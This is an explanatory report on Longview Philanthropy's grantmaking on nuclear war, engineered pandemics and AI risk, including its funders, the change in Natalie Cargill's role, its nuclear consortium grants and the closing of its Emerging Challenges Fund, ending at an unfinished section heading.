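# Longview Philanthropy's nuclear, biosecurity and AI funding, and Natalie Cargill's part in it

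## What is Longview Philanthropy, and what was Natalie Cargill's role?

Longview Philanthropy is a non-profit organisation that gives wealthy donors free advice and makes its own grants, aiming to make a global catastrophe less likely. Natalie Cargill, a former barrister, founded it in 2018. Most of its grants address risks from advanced AI, pandemics (especially engineered ones) and nuclear war. It has offices in Washington, San Francisco and London. At the end of November 2026 it listed 35 staff, up from 24 in late 2025.

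For a time Longview worked within Effective Ventures, a charity that hosted several projects of the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. It now runs through a US public charity and a UK not-for-profit company. In April 2026 these were still independent bodies with separate boards, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Organisational Structure*. By November the UK company had become a subsidiary of the US charity, as Longview's *Organizational Structure* shows.

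### The three risks and the terms for them

A *global catastrophic risk* is the risk of an event that would kill or gravely harm people on a worldwide scale, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. *Existential risk* is a narrower term for the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A nuclear war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. How much that difference matters to someone depends partly on whether they accept *longtermism*, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. Longtermists consider extinction far worse than even a very deadly war because it would also prevent future generations from existing. Someone who wants to avoid a nuclear war in their own lifetime can fund the same work without holding any view on longtermism.

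Longview has drawn on all of these ideas. The US charity's 2024 tax return, available on Siviq, a site that republishes the filings of American non-profits, gives its mission as to "move as much impact-adjusted money as possible" to people working on catastrophic and existential risks. "Impact-adjusted" presumably means that a dollar counts for more when Longview expects it to do more good. The organisation's public fund, now the Emerging Challenges Fund, started in August 2022 as the Longtermism Fund. However, Longview's August 2026 home page, *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*, does not use the word "longtermism". It appeals instead to challenges that could transform the world within decades and have effects for centuries, which donors can care about without accepting as many philosophical claims.

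According to *Longview Philanthropy*, a profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Longview's AI funding supports technical safety research, policy work and the training of experts. In biosecurity, it supports defensive biotechnology and stronger international norms. In its nuclear work, it opposes arms races, weapons systems it considers destabilising, and unintended escalation. Catastrophic risk is the core of Longview's work, but the profile says it has also made substantial grants and recommendations in global priorities research (the study of which problems most deserve attention), media, global health and animal welfare.

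### How the advice and the funds work

Longview designed its service for major donors, whom it defines as people who give more than $1 million a year. Some have given for decades and others have never made a large gift. A newcomer might start with a series of expert-led lessons or a residential summit, then draw up a giving plan with help from Longview's staff. The staff also investigate possible recipients and write short analyses of the most promising ones, looking for funding gaps that other funders have overlooked or cannot fill alone. They favour grants that might attract matching money or get a new project started. After the grants are made, they report the results to the donor.

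Donors can use Longview's research to decide which organisations to give to directly, or they can pay into one of its pooled funds and let Longview's grantmakers choose the recipients. Anyone could give to the two public funds, the Emerging Challenges Fund (which closes in 2026) and the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. Donors to private funds, such as the Frontier AI Fund for those giving over $100,000, get fuller reporting and some confidential information.

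Longview says it directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice the 2024 figure. It expected to pass $100 million in 2026, according to its job advertisement *Head of Development Operations* (2025). Small donors account for very little of the 2025 total. The Emerging Challenges Fund took in $1.5 million from 2,171 people that year, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, a fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum. That is about 2.5% of $60 million.

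The total Longview has "directed" is broader than what it has granted, because it includes money that donors gave on Longview's advice, which may never pass through Longview's accounts. The US charity itself paid out only $1.35 million in grants in 2024, according to its tax return on Siviq, though that return leaves out the UK company. The total also includes whatever those donors would have given to the same recipients without advice. It is therefore a poor measure of how much extra money the work on these risks has received because Longview exists, though it is a reasonable measure of how much money Longview is involved with.

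### Who pays the running costs

Longview avoids one common conflict of interest because it earns no fee or commission from the donors it advises. It therefore loses no income when it tells one of them that a favourite project is weak. But funders still have to pay its staff, which raises the question of whether Longview is independent of those funders.

They are philanthropists as well. The forum profile *Longview Philanthropy* names Open Philanthropy, Martin Crowley, Tom Crowley, Likith Govindaiah, Justin Rockefeller and Rafael Albert, and mentions several other individuals and foundations without naming them. Only the contribution from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is public. Its grants database has ten entries for Longview, totaling about $22.3 million. About $20.0 million of that is general support, and the rest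 went to particular projects, including $500,000 for nuclear grantmaking and about $770,000 for AI policy work at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

One grant makes up most of the general support. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)* (2024) lists $15.2 million for operational costs, which Open Philanthropy later revised to $16.0 million. The US charity spent $3.3 million in total in 2024, including grants. The UK company also had costs, and a grant of this size may well cover several years, so these figures don't show what share of Longview's costs the grant covered. They suggest that Longview would have had to shrink, or find a lot of money quickly, if Open Philanthropy had stopped funding it.

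This matters because Open Philanthropy also makes grants to reduce AI and pandemic risks. A donor might go to Longview for an opinion independent of the field's biggest funder, and would want to know that the same funder covers much of Longview's operating costs. There is no public sign that Open Philanthropy has interfered with any grant, but its funding could affect Longview's advice without interference, because organisations tend to find core funding more easily when their views are close to their funder's.

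Longview has lost a big backer before. By July 2022 it had received $15 million from the Future Fund, according to an older entry on the same forum, also titled *Longview Philanthropy*. The Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ended when FTX collapsed that November.

Between 9 and 30 November 2026, Longview Philanthropy added a statement on independence to its team page, saying that it takes no donations from companies or industry bodies with a direct commercial interest in its areas of work. The ban covers frontier AI companies (those building the most advanced systems), their founders and board members, and any foundations these people control. Donors cannot direct or approve Longview's grant evaluations or its choice of focus areas. The rule directly addresses commercial conflicts of interest, which are a current problem for anyone who advises on AI safety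 while AI companies are making their founders very rich. It addresses dependence on a single philanthropic funder only through the promise that donors have no say over evaluations.

One funder also sits on the US charity's board. Justin Rockefeller, whom the forum profile names among those paying the running costs, became one of its three directors in December 2024. Donors often sit on the boards of American charities. The charity reported all three directors as independent on its tax return, which is correct under American rules because a donation does not by itself make a director non-independent.

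### Cargill's career and her change of role

Before Longview, Cargill practised as a barrister (a lawyer who argues cases in court) at Serjeants' Inn Chambers in London and worked with the United Nations Human Rights Council. She has a double first-class degree from Oxford. Her staff biography, Longview Philanthropy's *Natalie Cargill*, describes her job at Longview as working one-on-one with philanthropists to plan and carry out their giving. She also became the organisation's public face to some degree, speaking at universities, at the technology conference Web Summit, on the BBC and, in April 2023, at TED.

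Cargill held a strong formal position in the early years of Longview's present legal structure. She and Simran Dhaliwal, Longview's chief executive, became directors of the UK company on 26 October 2022. Companies House's *LONGVIEW INC. LTD* shows that they were still its only directors in June 2024. The US charity's return for 2024 lists Cargill as president and principal officer, but other people held the three voting seats on its board. She left the UK board by April 2026, while she was still president. Dhaliwal remained on it with three others, and Longview Philanthropy listed Cargill on neither board.

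Longview Philanthropy dropped "President" from Cargill's title later in 2026. On 22 June the biography still called her "Founder & President". On 2 November the organisation's team page listed her only as founder, with a single line saying she founded it in 2018, and named Katie Hearsum as president. If both pages were up to date, the change happened between those dates, but staff pages often lag behind events, so it could have happened earlier.

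Longview does not appear to have announced the change or given a reason for it, and there is no readily available public information about what Cargill has done since. The dates alone are not enough to tell why she left.

Hearsum took over Cargill's title of president, but Cargill's work with philanthropists, which had been the centre of her job, now falls under Alysha Glenn, the chief partnerships officer. Hearsum joined Longview in July 2021 as a senior operations analyst and became chief operating officer in February 2024. Longview Philanthropy's *Katie Hearsum*, a biography from early 2026, still listed her under that title. As president she continues to oversee operations.

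### Who decides on grants

Dhaliwal coordinates research, grantmaking and advising across the organisation. Two program directors under her lead the grantmaking, Carl Robichaud on nuclear weapons policy and Michael Aird on AI. Aird arrived around the start of 2026, so his time at Longview overlapped with Cargill's presidency by some months at most. Longview's team page lists no director for biosecurity, although biological threats remain among the risks the two programs aim to reduce.

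Given this division of labour, the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund can only partly be credited to Cargill. She founded the organisation that runs it, and she was still there when Longview began making nuclear grants in December 2021. Since her job was to help philanthropists plan their giving, she may also have brought in some of the money. But Robichaud leads the program, and he was already its director in 2024, when Cargill was president. There is no public evidence that she picked its grants or set its strategy. She may have had considerable influence on the decision to enter the nuclear field, since a founder's influence on the choice of causes can go largely undocumented. The choice of individual grants is better credited to Robichaud and his colleagues. From November 2026 at the latest, Longview makes its grants without Cargill in its leadership.

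## How does the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund try to reduce the risk of nuclear war?

The Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund pays for policy research, unofficial talks between rival powers and the training of nuclear experts. Longview hopes this work will influence the small group of officials and advisers who decide how countries build, deploy and might use nuclear weapons. The fund grew out of a grantmaking program that Longview began in December 2021, when the field was losing its largest private funder.

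### The MacArthur Foundation's exit

That funder was the MacArthur Foundation, a large American grantmaker. Kit Harris, a Longview staff member, explained Longview's reasoning in *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* (2022). MacArthur had recently provided about half of all philanthropic money for nuclear security, so its departure would probably leave many capable people without support. Harris also thought it was a good time to steer the field towards especially important goals, presumably because organisations that need a new funder are more open to changing what they do.

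Accounts give different dates for MacArthur's exit because it took about four years. MacArthur reviewed its strategy in late 2020 and ended the program earlier than planned, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). It put about $30 million into a last set of grants, made the final ones in 2022, and closed the program in 2024. Longview's date of 2020 is the year of the review, and Harris's date of 2023 is when the last grants were planned to end.

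Estimates of the money involved vary even more. Harris cites one count of $51.9 million for 2018, 54% of it from MacArthur, and another of $81 million, 45% from MacArthur. Totals also swing widely from year to year. A question on a forecasting site, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists $83.7 million for 2018, $33.5 million for 2020 and $27.2 million for 2021. One large multi-year grant can distort a single year's total, so an average is more useful. Alexandra Toma's *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022) puts the average for 2014 to 2020 at about $47 million a year, of which about $15 million, or roughly a third, came from MacArthur.

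Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* now puts the total at about $45 million a year, with less than half going to the work most relevant to catastrophic risk. That total is close to the old average before adjusting for inflation. If the two counts are comparable, other funders have replaced more of MacArthur's money than Longview's account of the gap suggests.

The US government budgets about $2.3 billion a year for civilian nuclear risk reduction (arms control, safeguards and threat reduction), some fifty times the philanthropic total, which makes nuclear risk look less neglected. But Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, argues in *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up* that only philanthropists can fund certain kinds of work, such as lobbying, or policy efforts that should not originate within one national government.

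### The $10 million plan

Harris expected the program to make up to $10 million in grants at first, and more if its staff found strong enough opportunities. Longview had committed only one grant by then, of $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, an American think tank. Most of it paid for developing and promoting changes to the weapons countries buy and how they deploy them, to make conflicts less likely to escalate into nuclear war. Smaller parts paid for a fellowship for new nuclear security staff and a pilot project to find a way of calculating the effects of nuclear weapons that more experts would accept. Longview liked the Council's focus on war between the major powers, its specific proposals and its contacts in the US security establishment.

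Harris left later grants to two co-leads, Robichaud and Matthew Gentzel, who now manage the fund together. Robichaud ran the field's second-largest grantmaking program, at the Carnegie Corporation of New York, until 2021. Open Philanthropy's $500,000 nuclear grant from April 2022 was for two years of his grantmaking, according to its *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking*. Gentzel had worked on AI policy at OpenAI and as an analyst at the US Department of Defense.

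In December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, Longview withdrew the $10 million figure, saying that the amount was undecided while it looked for new funders. Longview did not mention FTX in its note, but Todd says the Future Fund was going to provide about $10 million a year and the collapse ended that plan. It is not clear whether any of the Future Fund money that Longview had already received was for nuclear work.

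The program was left with about $500,000 to give away in 2023, according to Todd. Open Philanthropy did not fill the gap, because it had raised its bar for grants and was concentrating on AI safety and biosecurity. Toma had predicted that MacArthur's exit would leave the field only about $5 million a year short, assuming Longview would supply $10 million. With $500,000 from Longview, the same calculation gives a shortfall of more than $14 million.

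Longview does not appear to have published the date it opened the pooled fund to donors. Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages effective giving, implies in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* that the fund was running by the time the charity updated its recommendations after a 2023 review of grantmakers. The program has since recovered, and in 2026 Longview reported four full-time nuclear grantmakers and more than 50 grants to date.

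### How the three kinds of grant should lower risk

Applied research starts from a specific way a war could turn nuclear. For example, a satellite that warns of nuclear attack might also support ordinary military operations. An enemy might attack it to win a conventional battle, and the victim might mistake this for the start of a nuclear strike. A researcher can describe the danger, work out a remedy (such as an agreement to leave those satellites alone) and ask officials whether it is practical. Governments usually won't adopt the remedy straight away. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* describes the aim as having proposals ready for when a political opportunity comes. It cites as a precedent the Nunn-Lugar program, which greatly reduced the former Soviet arsenal. Philanthropists had paid for early work on the idea, so a concrete proposal existed when the Soviet Union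 collapsed.

Longview, for example, gave $52,000 through its mixed fund to a 2023 project on escalation at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank separate from the Carnegie Corporation. James Acton and Jamie Kwong planned workshops where experts would map possible routes to nuclear war, estimate how likely each was and compare ways of blocking them. A report and briefings for decision-makers would follow, according to Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund August 2023 Grants Report* (2023). There is no readily available account of whether any government changed a policy as a result.

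Track 1.5 dialogues bring together officials and outside experts from rival countries, while Track 2 dialogues involve only outside experts. Participants aren't negotiating for their governments, so they can speak more freely about what their side fears and which moves it would interpret as preparation for an attack. They then brief officials at home. If this works, each government is less likely to misread the other, and in a crisis some people on both sides already know each other. The briefings are the weakest step, because the talks do little to prevent a war if no leader listens to the participants.

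Longview points to the Pugwash Conferences, which brought scientists together across the Iron Curtain and helped shape the 1963 test ban treaty and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. It has recently helped fund projects including a $190,000 Carnegie Endowment project on relations between China and the West and a $487,000 three-part dialogue, led by the Council on Strategic Risks, on keeping nuclear weapons out of space. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists both awards. They date from January 2026, so it is too early to expect much from them.

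Talent development takes the longest to have an effect. A fellowship teaches someone with technical training how nuclear policy works, they take a government job, and perhaps years later they give better advice on an important decision. Longview's first grant included such a fellowship, but Longview does not appear to have published where the fellows went. In the MacArthur evaluation, a few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. Training more people may therefore achieve little unless someone also funds jobs for them.

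### Evidence of results

Longview says it checks in regularly with the organisations it funds and assesses whether each grant has made the world better, how the results compare with its expectations and whether it would make the grant again. It offers its major donors reports on outcomes. The public can see descriptions of some grants and the sums awarded, but Longview does not appear to publish these assessments for the nuclear program. Giving What We Can has not evaluated the fund.

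The best public evidence on these methods therefore comes from MacArthur's grants. ORS Impact's *Nuclear Challenges* (2020), an evaluation MacArthur commissioned, covered 228 grants worth $100.8 million. It found that the recipients had built a stock of credible policy proposals and helped keep channels between governments open. They had also contributed to some specific decisions when governments were already considering a change, including the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina. This fits Longview's idea of having proposals ready in advance. But the gains from dialogue were mostly "palliative", meaning they slowed a decline without reversing it, and several treaties collapsed during the same period.

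In the comments on Todd's post, one reader reported a minority view among experts that MacArthur had good reason to leave because it had seen too little impact for its money. Another replied that the disappointing evaluation concerned only MacArthur's attempt to eliminate the materials used in nuclear weapons, not nuclear grantmaking in general. That is only partly right, because the evaluation also looked at policy research and at Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues, and it was unclear whether these would lead to larger changes that depend on top leaders.

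The finding is less damaging for Longview than for MacArthur, because Longview wants to prevent a war, and stopping a bad situation from getting worse may be enough for that. But nobody can observe a war that a grant prevented. James McKeon, a program officer at the Carnegie Corporation, said that every day without nuclear use could count as a success but that funders want to be more specific, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025).

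### Why great-power war and not general disarmament?

Longview concentrates on war involving the US, Russia and China because it considers this the most extreme nuclear risk. The world has about 12,200 nuclear weapons, most of them American or Russian. About 2,100 are on high alert, ready to launch within minutes, and China is adding roughly 100 warheads a year. Longview estimates that a nuclear war could cause as much carnage in a few days as either world war. Fallout, famine and infrastructure collapse could then threaten billions more people.

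Longtermists have a further reason for this focus. Toma reports Robichaud's argument that even a nuclear war that did not threaten extinction could make other existential risks worse, for example by pushing frightened governments to rely on AI too quickly. Longview also thinks the non-profit sector pursues too many nonproliferation and disarmament goals for the money it has.

Disarmament groups do not appear to have criticised Longview by name, but their case for eliminating nuclear weapons applies to its work. Ploughshares' *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026) traces that foundation's origins to a warning by the physicist Owen Chamberlain that nuclear weapons would destroy civilisation unless people got rid of them. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of at least one war in a century would be about 63%, and halving the yearly risk would still leave it at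 about 39%. That reduction would be very valuable, but only removing the weapons would bring the risk close to zero.

The disagreement is also about deterrence, the idea that the threat of retaliation prevents attack. MacArthur's last grants were partly meant to seed research that would ultimately replace deterrence theory as the main way of thinking about nuclear strategy, according to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*. Longview's first listed priority is "future-proofing nuclear deterrence". Someone who expects deterrence to fail eventually could reasonably object that this priority helps preserve a dangerous system.

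Longview has the stronger case for the next decade or two. The major powers are not negotiating even modest limits on their arsenals, let alone abolition, and a lower yearly risk leaves more time in which disarmament might become possible. Some projects, such as research on verifying treaty compliance, would also help with both aims. The case for leaving out smaller nuclear powers is weaker. Longview's focus on three countries is easier to defend by how bad a war would be than by how likely it is, because a first nuclear strike could easily come from elsewhere. Toma lists Iran and North Korea among five sources of rising danger, and the arms control scholar Michael Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, counted four pairings of nuclear-armed competitors.

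### Priorities since New START expired

New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor under negotiation. For the first time since the 1970s, the two countries have no agreed limits. As Toma warned in 2022, they have also lost a source of information about each other's forces. Military planners who lack information often prepare for the worst.

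Longview now funds research on what arms control could look like without New START and how to bring reluctant governments into talks. China's reluctance is a large part of the difficulty. Axios reported in 2025 that President Trump was unlikely to negotiate another major treaty without China, which had turned down talks the year before, citing weapons sales to Taiwan.

Longview's other main priority is the effect of new military technology, especially AI. Deterrence depends on each country believing that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to hit back. AI-enabled targeting could weaken that belief if it can combine satellite images and other data to find missile launchers that used to be safe in hiding. A country that fears losing its weapons has a reason to use them early in a crisis, even if its rival's targeting works less well than it fears. Missile defence, such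 as the planned American "Golden Dome", adds to the problem because a country may doubt that its few surviving missiles would get through.

AI poses a different risk in command and control, the procedures and communications leaders use to order or stop a launch. AI might help leaders make sense of confusing data, but it might also produce a convincing false alarm and leave them less time to question it. Longview funds analysis of how these systems affect escalation, and does not regard new technology as destabilising in itself.

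### The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers

Longview often shares the cost of its grants with other funders. In April 2025 it helped launch the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. They pledged up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie, according to its *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025). Pooling money lets the members back larger projects than they could alone, according to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*.

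The first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications. In January 2026 the Consortium chose 12 projects and gave them $5.44 million. Longview says the promising proposals totalled more than $68 million, so the Consortium could fund only about 8% of them by value. This suggests that the field lacks money more than ideas, although the funders themselves judged which proposals were promising.

Longview contributed to ten of the 12 projects:

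| Recipient | Subject | Total award |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | Tools for deterrence and managing escalation | $680,000 |
| New America | Whether deterrence can be restored after it fails | $650,000 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Verifying the Outer Space Treaty | $600,000 |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | Modelling the effects of nuclear war | $491,000 |
| Council on Strategic Risks | Dialogue on nuclear weapons in space | $487,000 |
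| Verification Research, Training and Information Centre | Estimating China's nuclear program from open sources | $473,500 |
| Perry World House | US-China confidence-building and new technology | $385,000 |
| Center for a New American Security | Russian opportunism during a crisis in two regions | $317,500 |
| Foreign Policy Research Institute | Modelling nuclear escalation in orbit | $275,000 |
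| Carnegie Endowment | A strategic agenda for China and the West | $190,000 |

These awards total about $4.5 million, but the Consortium's announcement does not give Longview's share. Every project also had at least one other funder, so it is hard to tell which would have gone ahead without Longview.

Some of this research could do harm as well as good. A careful public estimate of China's arsenal might calm exaggerated fears in Washington, or it might strengthen the argument for building more American weapons. The Consortium now asks applicants who work on transparency to explain why their project would reduce nuclear risk rather than increase it, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026).

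The second call offers up to $1 million per project. It gives low priority to public awareness campaigns that have no clear route to influencing nuclear decisions, which covers much of what a mass disarmament movement would do. This favours expert influence over popular pressure, even though the MacArthur evaluation listed the lack of public engagement among the field's weaknesses. Applications closed on 29 May 2026, with decisions due in late autumn or winter. By early December the Consortium did not appear to have announced any awards.

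## What did Longview fund against pandemics, and why is its mixed fund closing?

Longview's best-documented biosecurity grants were small and came from the Emerging Challenges Fund, the mixed public fund that also paid for AI and nuclear work. From 2022 to 2024, the fund gave a total of $290,000 to projects that dealt only with biosecurity, less than most of the Consortium's individual nuclear awards.

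### The case on engineered pandemics

Longview thinks the worst biological risks come from synthetic biology, the design and construction of new genetic material and organisms. The Black Death, a natural pandemic, killed between a quarter and a half of everyone in Europe, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Biosecurity*, and the Soviet Union later tried to turn the bacterium that caused it into a weapon. An engineered disease could be worse. Jaime Yassif and two co-authors argue, in an essay reprinted by Paxton (2024) in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, that scientists can make a pathogen more lethal and more contagious than anything likely to evolve by chance, and that nobody knows the upper limit of the damage.

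The other half of the case is the number of people who could do this. Longview Philanthropy says in *Grantmaking* that thousands of individuals can already manufacture dangerous pathogens. It doesn't explain how it reached that number, and not every dangerous pathogen could cause a pandemic. On its biosecurity page, Longview describes the ability of many thousands of people to start new pandemics as a future development. The argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, because if the number keeps rising, it becomes harder to rely on every one of those people being careful and well-intentioned.

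Longview's approach to pandemics is to support defensive biotechnology and global norms. Better protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and broad testing would help against an engineered disease, whoever made it, and against a natural outbreak. They are also harder to misuse than research on pathogens. Norms are meant to reduce the number of governments and scientists who attempt something dangerous, and to get countries to adopt the defences. Even before COVID-19, Longview was looking for projects that could speed up vaccine production.

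### Discouraging governments from building bioweapons

The largest biosecurity grant, $100,000 in August 2023, went to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security non-profit that also works on biological threats. The grant paid mainly for a workshop on how to make governments less willing to develop biological weapons.

Restricting materials is unlikely to stop a government from developing biological weapons, because it has money and trained scientists, and much of the equipment also has ordinary medical uses. NTI instead tries to change what the government expects to gain. More transparency would make a weapons program harder to hide, and better attribution, the ability to trace an attack to its source, would make it harder to strike anonymously. Accountability would mean that a government caught breaking the rules could expect to face consequences. The Biological Weapons Convention,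 the treaty that has banned these weapons since 1975, has no mechanism for monitoring or enforcement.

Transparency could also prevent a government from wrongly suspecting a rival of having a bioweapons program and starting its own in response. The project's essay collection cites a study of 44 countries suspected of pursuing bioweapons since 1915. Of these, 23 had or probably had a program at some point, but 18 probably never did.

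The workshop took place in November 2023, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative launched the essays at a meeting of the treaty's members in Geneva in December 2024. Some contributors doubted parts of the plan. The essays on transparency and on attribution both concluded that transparency was necessary but not sufficient. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warned against trying to deter attackers by telling them that defences would stop them, because those defences are generally weak and the policy might encourage attacks. Her warning also applies to Longview, since defensive technology can only deter attackers if it works.

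In its 2024 summary of the fund's results, Longview Philanthropy says the project "shaped the Biological Weapons Convention". This seems too strong. NTI presented ideas to people who might use them, and in their introduction Paxton and Yassif call the collection an introductory effort. There is no public sign that the treaty's members have adopted any of the collection's proposals.

There was also a question about whether NTI needed the money. SoGive, a group that analyses charities, had recently published a post about NTI's reserves. Giving What We Can, which wrote the fund's early reports, replied that the grant was restricted to work unlikely to happen otherwise, and took no view on SoGive's post. The restriction ensured that the money went to the workshop, but NTI may still have been able to pay for it with its own money.

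### Staff for a research centre

The Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics, a group of epidemiologists at Harvard, received $80,000 towards the salary of its director of research and administration. The centre estimates how diseases spread, studies how to test vaccines and trains future epidemiologists. Its director, Marc Lipsitch, was also spending about a quarter of his time advising the US government's outbreak forecasting centre.

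Most of the centre's money came from the government and large foundations, which generally pay for research but not for the people who administer it. Longview expected a good administrator to make all of the centre's researchers more productive. This is a sensible use of a small grant, because a small shortfall in funding for overheads can hold up much more expensive work, but it is very hard to evaluate. Longview later reported that the grant supplemented research funding, which doesn't describe the grant's effect on the centre's work.

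### Testing far-UVC light

Far-UVC is ultraviolet light at wavelengths that inactivate germs in the air and on surfaces but appear to be safe for people. If it works well enough, lamps in offices, schools and hospitals could slow a new disease before anyone has identified it. In 2023 the fund gave $50,000 to Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit that was developing a plan for the technology. Another Longview fund or partner also gave money to the project.

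Explaining its support for Blueprint, Longview Philanthropy describes two safety questions about far-UVC light, one about skin and one about eyes. The outermost skin cells absorb most of the light, and they have no nucleus, so they contain no DNA for it to damage. The effects on eyes are less well studied. The American workplace exposure limit for eyes is about a third of the limit for skin, and some people have reported discomfort at higher levels. Blueprint asked researchers to find out at what exposure irritation starts, what causes it and how quickly it goes away.

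Air quality is the other concern. Far-UVC produces a little ozone, which can react with chemicals such as the lemon scent in cleaning products to form fine particles that are bad for the lungs. Researchers would need to measure how much of this happens in real rooms. They would also need better estimates of the harm, since all the estimates for indoor ozone went back to a single 2016 paper on outdoor ozone.

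The answers would help regulators set exposure limits as high as is safe, so that the lamps kill as many germs as possible. They would also help Longview decide how much more to spend on far-UVC, so the research could be worth paying for even if the results were disappointing. Longview's main doubt was whether the technology would do much against the worst pandemics. The lamps were too expensive for a large share of indoor spaces, and Longview expected companies to do most of the work of making them cheaper.

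Longview had also worked on far-UVC outside the fund. Open Philanthropy gave it $225,000 for two expert meetings, one in late 2022 and a larger one in 2023. According to Open Philanthropy, the second was to bring together several dozen experts to write a research agenda, and the biologist Kevin Esvelt was to be one of its two hosts.

### SecureBio and the screening of DNA orders

Esvelt also leads SecureBio, which received $60,000 in the fund's first round. SecureBio's interests include preventing the misuse of DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order. Companies that screen their orders compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check who the customer is before shipping.

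Almost every route to an engineered pandemic depends on synthetic DNA, and a small number of companies make the more complex kinds, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a report from the American think tank IFP. It estimates that about 80% of commercial providers would have to screen orders for the risk to fall meaningfully. Not every company has to screen, as long as a would-be attacker can't tell which ones do.

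Longview's grant probably did little for screening directly. The money was for research scientists, a trial of air sanitisation and a new policy unit, according to Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022). The fund's published lists include no grant to SecureDNA, a separate screening service that Esvelt co-founded.

### How the Emerging Challenges Fund worked

Longview and Giving What We Can launched the fund in August 2022 for donors who wanted to support this kind of work without following the field closely. They hoped it might, in the best case, grow like GiveWell, the charity evaluator that directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year. By December 2022 it had raised $175,000 from 295 donors, and by August 2023 over $750,000 from 598.

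Besides applying Longview's usual criteria, the fund preferred projects with a case that a wide range of donors could follow, and recipients that would benefit from having many donors instead of one large one. Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund* describes these as preferences, not strict rules.

The first test rules out some very good projects that are hard to explain or have to stay confidential. Longview could still support those through its private funds, which do not publish their reports. The second test partly answers a common objection to small donations. Large funders often respond to a grant from the fund by giving less to the same organisation, which makes the grant *fungible*, meaning that its real effect is to free another funder's money. But even if the organisation ends up with the same total, it depends less on one funder, which can matter a lot for a group that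 needs to look independent.

Longview's best example is its support for six European civil society groups in 2024. Officials had invited them to help draft the Code of Practice under the EU AI Act, which sets out how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the law. The groups needed money quickly and had to show that no single interest was paying for their opinions. Together they received $733,000.

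Giving What We Can stopped writing the fund's reports in November 2023 so it could evaluate Longview more impartially. When the fund closed, its listed managers were Dhaliwal, Robichaud, Gentzel and Zach Freitas-Groff, an AI program officer. The list included neither Cargill nor any biosecurity specialist.

### Where the money went

The published grants from the fund's first three years add up to $2.2 million:

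| Year | AI | Biosecurity | Nuclear | General or several causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $70,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 | $175,000 |
| 2023 | $430,000 | $230,000 | $72,000 | – | $732,000 |
| 2024 | $733,000 | – | $260,000 | $300,000 | $1,293,000 |
| Total | $1,233,000 | $290,000 | $347,000 | $330,000 | $2,200,000 |

AI received 59% of the money in 2023, biosecurity 31% and nuclear work 10%. In 2024 the European groups alone received 57%, and no grant went purely to biosecurity. The closest was $150,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that advises on both biosecurity and AI. Even if the whole grant counts as biosecurity, the area's share fell from 31% to 12%.

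These figures are approximate. The nuclear total for 2024 includes $50,000 for unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese, which may have covered other subjects. Longview's partners also paid for part of some projects, so the fund's grants do not always show how much a project received on Longview's advice.

Longview made six grants from the fund in 2025, mostly for work on AI, but its summary in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* gives no amounts. Some recipients worked on AI policy in the US and Europe, on training people for government jobs, or on US-China discussions of AI and arms control. Others studied what AI systems can do, how they might affect society and whether they could make biological attacks easier. The fund had granted more than $3.5 million by the time it closed, probably including at least about $1.3 million after 2024.

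### Why Longview closed the fund

In November 2025 Longview was still asking the public for donations to spend on projects it would investigate in 2026. It has since closed its mixed fund, and only donations received by 30 September 2026 count towards the last round of grants. Longview explains in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that running a public fund across several causes takes sustained time and attention, and that its comparative advantage is in advising major donors.

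This is easy to believe because the average donor gave about $690 in 2025. One person giving the $100,000 minimum for one of Longview's private funds contributed as much as about 145 average donors. The public fund also required published reports and grants that Longview could explain to everyone.

But a private fund with a few rich donors cannot offer the backing of thousands of small donors, which helped the European groups. Similar groups will now have to find that support elsewhere. Longview directs its former donors to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, which covers the same risks, though Longview says it has not evaluated that fund in depth. The Risks and Resilience Fund used to give some of its own money to the Emerging Challenges Fund.

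Longview promised a final grant report before the end of 2026. It had not published the report by late November, so it is not yet clear whether the last round included any biosecurity work.

### Biosecurity without a program

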